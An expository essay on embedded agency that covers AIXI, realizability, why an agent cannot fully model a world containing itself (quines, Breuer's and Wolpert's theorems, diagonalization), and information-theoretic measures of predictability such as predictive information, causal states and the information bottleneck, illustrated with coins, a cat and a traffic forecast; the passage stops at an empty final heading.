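# How an agent inside the world can represent the limits of its own predictions

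## What changes when the predictor is part of the world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or computer program that makes predictions and acts on them. Such an agent has finite memory and finite time to think, and other parts of the world can react to its predictions. The study of embedded agents belongs to the theory of rational agency and draws on probability theory, the theory of computation and game theory. Much of the mathematics in those fields instead describes an agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Such an agent is usually called dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

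### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button presses. He also doesn't need to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game.

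Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to predict. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, so she has no function she can feed her options into one at a time. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, so she can improve her own workings and the world can damage them. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these complications as separate. For example, an environment much larger than Emmy may contain a copy of her, which makes it unclear where her outputs end and the rest of the world begins.

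An agent inside the world remains smaller than the world even when engineers scale it up. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, compared three set-ups. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the environment usually has a bounded capacity, and a scaled-up agent can in principle outgrow it. In the idealized theory of universal intelligence, agent and environment are both unbounded. In their own proposal, the embedded agent is a finite region of a larger computation. Their examples include Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. However large the region is, the grid has more capacity than the agent inside it.

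### AIXI, the dualistic agent in one line

The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, built it from two existing parts: decision theory, which settles how to act when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when they are not. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the action that AIXI takes in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles:

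$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine that runs it on the agent's actions $a$ and returns observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far, so AIXI learns by eliminating those that contradict its history. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may do and pick the best action at every later step until the end of the agent's life.

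No computer can run this procedure exactly. Some uncomputable quantities are still "limit computable", which means that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI as normally defined is not even limit computable, partly because two actions may have exactly equal value and ties are hard to detect. An agent that accepts a small shortfall ε from the best achievable reward is limit computable, once the definition of expected reward is adjusted. AIXI nevertheless remains a standard reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of a formal measure of machine intelligence, but calls the uncomputability of both the agent and the measure "the big crux".

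The problem for embedded agency is that AIXI considers only environments that a machine can compute or at least approximate from below, a class that does not include AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore leave out any world containing another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original agent as a Cartesian dualist, in that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Researchers have since built variants that model themselves.

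Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is an idealization, which nobody expects to run. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who defends an abstract model against a programmer's complaint that it would never finish. But they object that AIXI leaves out the thing they want to understand. It explains good reasoning using an agent far larger than its world, and it's not obvious that shrinking the agent yields an approximation of the same reasoning. That seems right as far as prediction goes, because making Alexei smaller would not put him inside the game.

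### Prior, posterior and realizability

AIXI reasons in the Bayesian way, which begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Bayes' law turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis $h$ given the evidence $e$:

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone takes one at random. The prior is 1/2 for each. After one toss lands heads, the posterior for the two-headed coin is 2/3. After three heads in a row it is 8/9, but a single tails would make it zero.

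This works because one of the two hypotheses is true. Realizability is the condition that the agent's prior gives the true world, including any other agents in it, some positive probability. Game theorists call it a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues restate the classic theorem that makes this condition valuable. When the condition holds, the agent's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities, even in an environment that keeps changing.

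Suppose the coin in the drawer is bent and lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Neither hypothesis describes it. After the first tails eliminates the two-headed coin, the agent is certain that the coin is fair and predicts heads with probability 1/2 forever, even though about 70 per cent of the tosses land heads.

### Entropy, mutual information and calibration

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome to which the agent gave probability $p$ carries a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and entropy is the average surprise:

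$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has about 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$. For example, suppose a woman watched a fair coin land yesterday, and her memory of the result is right eight times in ten. The result has 1 bit of entropy without her memory and about 0.72 bits given her memory, so the mutual information between the memory and the toss is about 0.28 bits. She can't get more information about the toss from that memory by concentrating harder.

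When realizability fails, Bayesian reasoning still limits the agent's surprise relative to that of each hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of hypotheses as experts and probabilities as trust. If the prior trust in an expert is $\pi(h)$, then over any sequence of evidence the agent's total surprise exceeds that expert's by at most $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$ bits. With two coins at 1/2 each, the agent's total surprise is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. The agent can still predict badly if all the experts are bad, as with the bent coin.

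A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which she gives probability $p$, a share of about $p$ occurs. For example, it should rain on roughly seven in ten of the days for which she announced a 70 per cent chance of rain. A useful forecast is calibrated and also carries information. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since somebody who says 50 per cent before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular toss.

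### Three limits

AIXI remembers its entire history perfectly, has unlimited computation, and faces an environment that reacts to its actions but never to its private predictions. An embedded agent cannot count on any of these conditions. Its limits involve information, computation and self-reference, which discussions of "bounded" agents often fail to distinguish.

The limit on information concerns what the agent can store. A shopkeeper who keeps only monthly totals cannot say how much she sold last Tuesday. The total rules out some answers, but it has little mutual information with that day's sales. More detailed records would have helped, but thinking harder doesn't. Emmy's limit is more severe because she lacks room for the hypotheses as well as the data. A Bayesian starts with many possible worlds and rules them out, while Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could reason if it can't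 store even one world that is correct in detail.

The limit on computation leaves an agent uncertain about what follows from information it has already stored. A diner who guesses the total of a long restaurant bill before adding it up is uncertain in this way. The items on the bill fix the total, so the entropy of the total given the items is zero, but she hasn't done the sum. This is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but can work out only a rough version of what they imply. Such an agent might be smaller than the world and still hold the right hypothesis. But it would have trouble using Bayes' law, which requires $P(e\mid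 h)$, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. If the agent can't work out what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much to change that hypothesis's probability when the evidence arrives.

Self-reference limits prediction in a different way, because the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. If a traffic service announces that the ring road will be clear at five o'clock, thousands of drivers may read this, take the ring road, and jam it. The service may have had perfect data and ample computing power, and its forecast may have been correct until it was published. In a mild case, some announcement may still be true after drivers respond to it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a harsher case, in which someone must map the final route of a road while the construction crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so every definite map is false, whoever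 draws it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A bigger ledger would not help the diner, nor would a calculator help the traffic service. In a real agent, the limits also worsen one another. To foresee how drivers will respond to its forecast, the traffic service has to store some description of them and compute their behaviour, while they are themselves trying to anticipate traffic.

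### Having a limit and representing it

Every physical predictor has these limits, even a pocket calculator, but few represent them. The woman who remembers coin tosses with 80 per cent accuracy has a limited memory whatever she says about it. She represents that limit only if the probabilities she states, or her choice of which questions to answer, reflect it.

If she reports whatever she remembers with 80 per cent confidence, she is calibrated, and her average surprise is 0.72 bits per toss. If she reports the same memories with 99 per cent confidence, her average surprise rises to about 1.34 bits. A stranger who saw nothing and says 50 per cent every time averages 1 bit. Ignoring her memory's faults therefore makes her forecasts worse than those of someone with no information, even though her memory does contain information about the coin.

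She can also represent the limit in more detail. Suppose half of her memories are vivid and always right, and half are faint and right only 60 per cent of the time. Her overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. If she can tell the two apart and states 100 per cent confidence in vivid memories and 60 per cent in faint ones, her average surprise falls to 0.49 bits. If she is allowed to skip questions, she can answer only when her memory is vivid and never be wrong. Either way, she needs a self-model, the part of an agent's world-model that describes the agent itself. Her self-model has to record how often each sort of memory is wrong, and she has to keep that record in the same unreliable memory.

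Ordinary probabilities can represent a forgetful witness's uncertainty. It is less clear that they can represent the diner's. If she gives a 30 per cent chance to the bill exceeding 100 pounds, she is sensibly allowing for the limits of her arithmetic, but she is breaking the usual rules of probability, under which the items on the bill make that claim either certain or impossible. The traffic service has a different problem. It can lower its stated confidence to allow for drivers' reactions, but drivers will react to the lowered figure too, so the figure it publishes has to be accurate after drivers have read it.

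An embedded agent faces the limits of the witness, the diner and the traffic service all at once. Keeping track of its own failings also takes memory and computing time that it needs for predicting everything else. What form of belief would let such an agent represent all three limits together?

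## Can a part of the world contain a complete model of the whole?

If Emmy could store a complete and accurate model of herself and her world, she would have much less ignorance to represent. Demski and Garrabrant rule this out in one sentence: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Their argument has three premises they state and one they leave implicit:

1. The agent is part of its environment.
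2. A model of the environment in every detail therefore includes a model of the agent in every detail.
3. A model of the agent in every detail is as big as the agent.
4. The agent's self-model is only a part of the agent, and a part is smaller than the whole.

It follows that no agent can model its environment in every detail. The first premise is true by definition for an embedded agent, and the second is hard to deny. But Demski and Garrabrant put "big" in quotation marks, and the strength of the argument depends on whether the word refers to the length of a description, the number of states a record must distinguish, or the time a simulation takes.

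### Describing one's own program

A program that prints its own text seems impossible at first. It would have to contain that text as well as an instruction to print it, and so would be longer than itself. Programmers nevertheless write such programs, which they call quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a string called `t`. The second line treats `t` as a template with a gap, marked `%r`, and fills the gap with `t` itself in quotation marks. The `\n` becomes a line break and the `%%` becomes a single percent sign, so the output is exactly the two lines above. The 20-character string is enough to produce the 40-character program because the program uses it twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap.

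Kleene's recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, extends this trick from printing to any computation. Let $Q$ be a program that takes two inputs, the text of some program $p$ and some ordinary data $x$. It might count the characters in $p$, or search $p$ for errors. The theorem guarantees a program $e$ that does the same thing to its own text. The construction takes three steps:

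1. For any program $p$, let $s(p)$ be the text of a program that, given $x$, runs $p$ on the pair $(p,x)$. Writing this text only requires copying $p$ into a template.
2. Let $d$ be a program that, given $(p,x)$, writes out $s(p)$ and then runs $Q$ on $(s(p),x)$.
3. Let $e$ be $s(d)$.

Running $e$ on $x$ means running $d$ on its own text and $x$, which means running $Q$ on $s(d)$ and $x$. Since $s(d)$ is $e$, the program has obtained its own text:

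$$e(x)=d(d,x)=Q(s(d),x)=Q(e,x)$$

The same construction can give an agent the source code of its whole world. Suppose the world is a program $W$ with a slot for an agent. Let $Q$ insert $p$ into that slot and reason about the result. The program $e$ then has the exact source code of a world that contains $e$. Demski and Garrabrant rely on this in an example where an agent and its universe refer to each other's code.

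So the third premise is false if "big" means the length of a description. A description of the whole can even be shorter than a description of one part. For example, a few words specify the list of all million-digit numbers, but most numbers on that list have no description much shorter than a million digits.

This exception to the argument is real but narrow. The program $e$ has its own text because of how somebody built it, not because it examined itself. An agent that learns about itself from observation isn't guaranteed to find its own text. A program's text also leaves out the current contents of its memory. Two copies of Emmy's program, running in Oslo and Lima, would have identical source code but different memories.

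### Recording one's complete present state

Suppose Emmy's memory has $n$ bits and her world, including that memory, has $N$ bits. The memory can be in $2^n$ states and the world in $2^N$. Each state of the world determines the state of her memory, so each memory state is compatible with $2^{N-n}$ world states on average. For example, a two-bit memory in a three-bit world has only four states to represent the world's eight. If the memory is a hundred bits smaller than the world, that average is about $10^{30}$.

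The same counting argument applies to Emmy's knowledge of herself. If she sets aside half of her memory as a record of the whole memory, the record has too few states to represent every state of the whole. She could count the entire memory as its own record, since any state matches itself, but she would then have no bits left to record anything outside it.

A regular world is a partial exception, because the count assumes that all $2^N$ states can occur. Imagine a wall of a million black or white tiles that repeats a pattern of ten tiles. The wall has only 1,024 possible states, and anyone who knows that it repeats can record all of it in ten bits. Entropy gives the general form. If $W$ is the state of the world and $M$ the state of an $n$-bit memory, then

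$$H(W\mid M)\ \ge\ H(W)-n$$

The memory can remove at most $n$ bits of uncertainty about the world. If the world has more than $n$ bits of entropy, some uncertainty must remain, and if it has less, the inequality allows complete knowledge.

Most conceivable worlds are not so regular. Fewer than one in 500 strings of $N$ bits have a description that is ten or more bits shorter than the string, because there are too few short descriptions. The actual world is obviously far more regular than a random string, but how far its regularity extends is an empirical question. Emmy would also have to be sure that the pattern holds everywhere, and she couldn't tell from her ten-bit record, which would be the same if one tile behind a cupboard were the wrong colour.

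Infinite worlds challenge the fourth premise. Such a world could be an endless row of cells, numbered from 1, in which cell $2k$ always has the same contents as cell $k$. The even-numbered cells, read in order, then reproduce the entire row, so a proper part of the row contains a complete record of the whole, including itself. A part therefore need not be smaller than the whole, although an agent with finite memory can't exploit this unless the world is also regular enough to compress.

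Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This result does not depend on size. It holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or by chance.

The argument relies mainly on two assumptions. The observer's only evidence about the whole is its own state, and at least two states of the whole leave it in the same state. The observer cannot tell those two states apart. This applies even to the endless row if its cells can vary independently. An observer made of the even-numbered cells would be in the same state whatever cell 7 contained. The self-copying row is an exception only because its law does not allow cell 7 to change unless the even-numbered cells change too.

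The word "present" matters too. Emmy can photograph a room where her notebook lies open, then paste the photograph into the notebook. The photograph may perfectly show the page as it was before, but it doesn't show the page with the photograph on it.

Physicists disagree about how much follows from Breuer's theorem. Breuer derived, as a corollary, that an observer cannot measure certain quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) uses the same picture of measurement from inside but reaches a different conclusion about what the observer can distinguish in the quantum case.

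*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) questions why anyone would expect a measuring apparatus to encode the state of a whole system that includes the apparatus. It adds that even an apparatus with enough capacity to encode everything else would not reveal whether its state matched what lay outside. For example, one line in a notebook has enough room to record whether a lamp is on, but a line that reads "on" will still read "on" just after somebody switches the lamp off.

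An agent that wants to represent its own reliability can't tell from a record alone whether the record is accurate, because accuracy is a relation between the record and the world. A second observer could check a notebook entry about a lamp against the lamp itself. But *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out, in connection with a related result, that the second observer faces the same problem about its own observations, and so on without end.

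*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) presents a deterministic toy theory of physics in which the agents that gather information are themselves physical systems. No agent in this theory can learn another system's complete state. An agent can learn several quantities at once only if they are compatible in a precise mathematical sense. The positions of two particles are compatible, for instance, but the position and momentum of one particle are not.

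The 2024 model assumed that an agent's record reflects only part of its own physical state. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) dropped that assumption and let the record be the agent's entire state. With partial information about how the measuring system started out, such an agent could still learn at most half of the other system's variables. If a repeated measurement had to give the same answer, some limit remained even for agents with full access to their own state. The agents generally faced more severe limits in predicting the future than in working out the past.

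In this model, a record is informative only to an agent that already knows how the measurement works and which states the measuring system could have started in. Gonda and colleagues treat that knowledge as background that need not be in the record, but Emmy would have to acquire it and keep it in her memory. The limits they find also depend on the interactions their toy physics allows, so those limits may not hold in other worlds.

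### Simulating oneself in advance

An agent with its own source code cannot simulate every step of its run and still have time to use the result. Suppose Emmy's whole run takes $T$ steps, and simulating each one takes her at least one step. The simulation then takes at least $T$ steps, and using the result takes at least one more. Her run would therefore take at least $T+1$ steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes $T$.

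This rules out a complete step-by-step simulation, and even a predictor that skips most of the steps can't be right about every program. Suppose a program $F$ takes the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1 and always announces the right digit before that program finishes. By the recursion theorem, there is a program $D$ that obtains its own text, runs $F$ on it, and outputs the other digit. $F$ is then wrong about $D$, which contradicts the assumption, so $F$ can't exist. Constructing a case that does the opposite of what is predicted for it is called diagonalization. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, traces limits on what a system can express about itself to a general form of this reasoning, which goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets.

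Diagonalization shows that every would-be universal predictor fails on at least one program, but it doesn't show that most programs are unpredictable. An agent that always outputs 1 can know this about itself. An agent that does whatever $F$ predicts makes the prediction true. The problem arises when something can consult the prediction and act differently, as drivers do with a traffic forecast.

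Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle, which can arise even when nothing acts contrary to a prediction. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram used the term for processes whose outcome nobody can find with much less work than it takes to run them. The time hierarchy theorem in complexity theory confirms that shortcuts are not always available, since machines given enough extra time can solve problems that no machine can solve without it.

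Many processes do have shortcuts. In rule 90, which Wolfram studied, each cell in a row turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step, and otherwise turns white. If the row starts with a single black cell, then after 1,048,576 steps exactly two cells are black, each 1,048,576 places from the starting cell. A little arithmetic gives this answer without running the steps, because the pattern follows the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle and 1,048,576 is a power of two. Rule 30, Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility, has an update rule about as simple.

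Even when a process is irreducible as a whole, an agent may be able to predict the parts that matter to it. Astronomers forecast eclipses without simulating every atom in the Moon because they can ignore nearly all the detail. Exact forecasts are sometimes easy too, even when the system has far more memory than the predictor. A caretaker who has just cut the power to a warehouse full of computers knows that they will compute nothing tonight.

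Irreducibility explains why an agent that knows the right laws and starting state can still be logically uncertain, because it may have no way to work out the billionth step before that step happens. However, irreducibility does not show that a part of the world can never predict the whole ahead of time.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The diagonal argument concerns computer programs. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves related limits on physical predictors, and these hold whatever the laws of physics are. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that those laws allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function $X(u)$ gives the device's configuration in history $u$. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its final answer, $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, and each answer must occur in some history.

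The device "weakly infers" a quantity $\Gamma$ if it can answer every question of the form "Does $\Gamma$ have the value $\gamma$?" More exactly, for each possible value $\gamma$ there must be a setup $x$ such that, in every history where $X(u)=x$,

$$Y(u)=+1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Gamma(u)=\gamma$$

Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the example of a device that answers a question at 11 a.m. about the sky at noon. If the sky can be clear or cloudy, the device must have one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?"

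This definition does not refer to computing power or time. It covers memory and observation as well as prediction, and the answer may come after the event. Every device still fails on some yes-or-no quantity, such as its own conclusion. If the question is "Will your answer be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

Wolpert also gives a version that looks like an ordinary question about the future. In a deterministic universe, the states in which the device's screen shows yes today lead to a definite group of states tomorrow. The device is asked whether tomorrow's state will fall outside that group. It will fall outside exactly when the screen does not show yes today, so either answer is wrong. Unlimited computing power would not help, nor would a program that already contained the correct answer. Wolpert concludes that, "in a limited sense", Laplace was wrong to think that someone who knew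 enough about the present state of a clockwork universe could predict its future without error.

He then considers whether two devices can infer each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other.

Suppose each device can infer the other. Then the first has a setup $x_1$ that guarantees $Y_1=Y_2$, and the second has a setup $x_2$ that guarantees $Y_2=-Y_1$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and in that history $Y_1=Y_2=-Y_1$, which is impossible.

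Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each location, each pointing up or down. The purple device chooses a row and the yellow device chooses a column. For the purple device to infer the yellow one, the two colours must always match in one row and always differ in another. Every column then contains at least one match and one mismatch, so the yellow device cannot infer the purple one.

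The theorem allows one device to infer the other, as long as the inference doesn't run both ways. Devices that are not distinguishable can weakly infer each other. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, and remarks that the limits are often irrelevant because people care about particular quantities rather than every function of the universe's history. These theorems concern guaranteed correctness, so they don't prevent a device from being right nearly all the time.

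A stronger result holds for emulation. One device "strongly infers" another if it can force the other into any chosen setup and correctly report the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Two agents therefore can't each contain a working emulator of the other in this sense, even though each might have a copy of the other's source code.

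### Can an agent compute how far ahead it predicts?

An agent that can't predict everything might at least hope to know when its predictions stop being reliable. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that this is impossible in general. The argument concerns chaotic environments, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\epsilon$ and the largest error the agent can tolerate is $\delta$, accuracy runs out after about

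$$T(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{C\epsilon}$$

Here $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow, and $C$ is a constant. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 per day and $\delta$ is a thousand times $C\epsilon$, the horizon is about seven days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about seven more days.

Ganguly's main proposition is that no consistent, computable reasoning system can compute how long its own predictor stays accurate, at most, for arbitrary deterministic environments with positive $\lambda$. To find that time, the system would have to check the predictor's error for every starting state and every length of time. Ganguly relates this task to the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness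 theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Ganguly calls this a proof sketch, and important steps are missing. A proof from the halting problem would normally construct, for each program, a chaotic environment in which the agent's horizon reveals whether that program stops. Ganguly gives no such construction, though one may well exist. The appeal to Gödel is weaker, because a system that can't prove its own consistency can still prove many statements about the errors of a particular predictor.

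There is also a tension with the formula for $T(\epsilon)$. Ganguly derives it from a lower bound on the growth of the error, so it gives an upper bound on the horizon. An agent that knows $\lambda$ and $C$ for its environment therefore needs to check only times up to that bound, because its predictions must have become inaccurate by then.

Even if someone completed the proof, it would show only that no single method gives the exact horizon in every environment. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) also gives only a proof sketch for its own theorem on limited self-awareness. It classifies many such results as limits on deduction, meaning limits on perfect certainty. An agent that predicts the weather in one valley doesn't need such a general method, and can often manage with a cautious bound on the horizon.

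Suppose Emmy can show that her error in forecasting a temperature at most doubles each day. The error starts at 0.01 degrees, and she can tolerate anything under 1 degree. After six days it is at most 0.64 degrees, so she can guarantee her forecast for six days. If rounding adds at most 0.01 degrees more each day, she can still guarantee it for five. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because she isn't trying to find the last day on which her forecast would be right.

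Her guarantee depends on the doubling rule, which she must establish from evidence about her world and her own calculations. The guarantee may also be far too cautious. If the error usually grows by a tenth each day and there is no rounding, her forecasts would typically stay within 1 degree for 48 days, eight times as long as she could guarantee.

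## Measuring how much of the future a limited agent can predict

A five-day guarantee covers only how long one of Emmy's forecasts will stay accurate, and many processes remain partly predictable forever. Information theory measures, in bits, how much she could learn about the future from everything she has seen.

### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define the predictive information of a process as the mutual information between its past and its future. Let $S(T)$ be the entropy of a stretch of observations that lasts $T$ steps. If the statistics of the process stay the same over time, a past of length $T$ and a future of length $T'$ share

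$$I_{\text{pred}}(T,T')=S(T)+S(T')-S(T+T')$$

Ten tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of 10 bits and twenty tosses have 20, so ten past tosses and ten future ones share 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 bits. A night watchman whose rota repeats every ten days is more predictable. Someone who knows the rota, but not which day of it the watchman is on, faces ten possibilities, so ten days of watching and twenty days both have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The past ten days and the next ten therefore share 3.32 + 3.32 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, which is the information about which day of the rota the watchman is on.

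Over long periods, the entropy of a process is usually the sum of a part proportional to $T$ and a part that grows more slowly, $S(T)=S_0T+S_1(T)$. The proportional part is fresh randomness and cancels in the formula for predictive information. If the future goes on forever, the predictive information is $S_1(T)$. So in any process that keeps producing fresh randomness, the share of the observations that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. An agent with a small memory may be able to discard nearly everything it sees, if it can work out what to keep.

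Bialek and colleagues distinguish three ways predictive information can change as the observed stretch of data gets longer. They illustrate these with simulated chains of a billion spins, tiny magnets that point up or down and influence one another. When each spin influenced only its neighbours, with a fixed strength, the predictive information stayed constant, because only the last spin helps to predict the next. When they redrew the strength at random every 400,000 spins, the predictive information grew with the logarithm of the length, because a longer stretch allows a better estimate of the current strength. When distant spins also influenced one another, the predictive information grew faster, as a power of the length, because longer stretches reveal ever weaker influences from further away.

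In the logarithmic case, the growth depends on how many unknown numbers the agent has to learn. If the rule behind the data has $K$ of them, then after $N$ observations the predictive information is roughly

$$\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$$

A bent coin has one unknown number, its bias, so each fourfold increase in the number of tosses adds about one bit of information about future tosses. Predictive information can grow faster, as a power of the number of observations, when no finite list of numbers describes the rule, for instance when an agent has to learn an arbitrary smooth curve.

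Predictive information also measures learning. After $N$ observations, an agent's average surprise at the next one is slightly higher than it would be if the agent had been watching forever. For the bent coin, this excess is about 0.007 bits after a hundred tosses. Bialek and colleagues show that the excesses from all the observations so far add up to the predictive information.

### The least memory that loses nothing

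Predictive information does not settle how much an agent has to remember. Suppose a cat sleeps in either the kitchen or the attic, and each night it moves to the other room with probability 0.1. In the long run it spends half its nights in each room, so tonight's room has an entropy of 1 bit for someone with no other information. If Emmy knows where the cat slept last night, she should give a 90 per cent chance to its sleeping there again. The entropy that remains is

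$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}+0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}=0.332+0.137=0.469$$

so the past carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about tonight. It carries no more than that about the whole future, because the cat's later moves depend on the past only through where it sleeps tonight. Earlier nights don't help either once Emmy knows about last night.

To gain those 0.531 bits, Emmy has to store one bit, "kitchen" or "attic". The field of computational mechanics has a method for finding the least memory an agent needs to predict as well as the full past allows. It groups pasts into causal states, with two pasts in the same state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states. A fair coin has one causal state and a complexity of zero, the watchman has ten and a complexity of 3.32 bits, and the cat has two and a complexity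 of 1 bit.

The memory needed for perfect prediction can hold very little information about the future. If the cat moved with probability 0.49, it would still have two causal states and Emmy would still need one bit of memory, but that bit would carry only about 0.0003 bits of information about tonight. If the probability were exactly 0.5, the two causal states would merge and she would need no memory.

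### A memory that is sometimes wrong

Now suppose the cat moves with probability 0.1 again, but Emmy keeps only a note of last night's room, and the note is wrong one time in ten, at random. The cat will sleep tonight in the room on the note if the note is right and the cat stays, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It will also sleep there if the note is wrong and the cat moves, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Emmy should therefore say 82 per cent and not 90. The entropy that remains is

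$$0.18\log_2\frac{1}{0.18}+0.82\log_2\frac{1}{0.82}=0.445+0.235=0.680$$

and her note carries 0.320 bits about tonight. If she ignores the faults in her notes and says 90 per cent, her average surprise is

$$0.82\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}+0.18\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}=0.125+0.598=0.723$$

which is a further 0.043 bits per prediction.

| What Emmy has | What she says | Average surprise (bits) | Gain over no record (bits) |
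|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Perfect record | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Faulty record | 82% | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| Faulty record | 90% | 0.723 | 0.277 |

She loses 0.211 bits because the note is faulty, whatever she predicts. She loses another 0.043 bits because she is overconfident, and she can recover those without improving her memory, as long as she knows how often it fails.

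Because Emmy's notes can be wrong, it is also worth keeping the note from the night before last, which helps her check last night's. If the notes were perfect, the older one would be irrelevant. If mistakes on different nights are independent and the two notes agree, she can be 88 per cent confident that the cat will sleep in the room they name. If they disagree, she should go with the newer note, but with only 63 per cent confidence. On average, the two notes together give her 0.370 bits of information about where the cat will sleep.

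### The information bottleneck

An agent might accept errors on purpose, to save memory. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, describes the best compromise. It is the memory $M$ of the past that minimizes

$$I(M;\text{past})-\beta\, I(M;\text{future})$$

The first term is the amount of information the memory holds about the past. The agent will store up to $\beta$ extra bits about the past to gain one more bit about the future. A memory can't hold more information about the future than about the past it records, so if $\beta$ is 1 or less, the agent does best to store nothing. As $\beta$ grows large, the best memory comes to distinguish all the causal states.

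For the cat, an empty memory remains the best choice until $\beta$ reaches about 1.56. When $\beta$ is 1.81, the best memory is a note that is wrong one time in ten. Such a note holds 0.531 bits about last night and 0.320 bits about tonight, so its score is 0.531 − 1.81 × 0.320 = −0.048, and lower scores are better. An empty memory scores 0 and a perfect note scores 1 − 1.81 × 0.531 = 0.039. (The figure 0.531 turns up twice only because the cat moves as often as the note is wrong.)

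The figure of 0.531 bits is an average per cat, which Emmy can approach only by recording many cats together, since a single note can't take up a fraction of a bit. With a suitable code, she could record the rooms of a thousand cats in little more than 531 bits if she accepted errors in about a tenth of the entries. The bottleneck is one way to choose a coarse-graining, but it doesn't guarantee that the current broad state will be enough to predict the next one.

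### The smallest model of what an agent can observe

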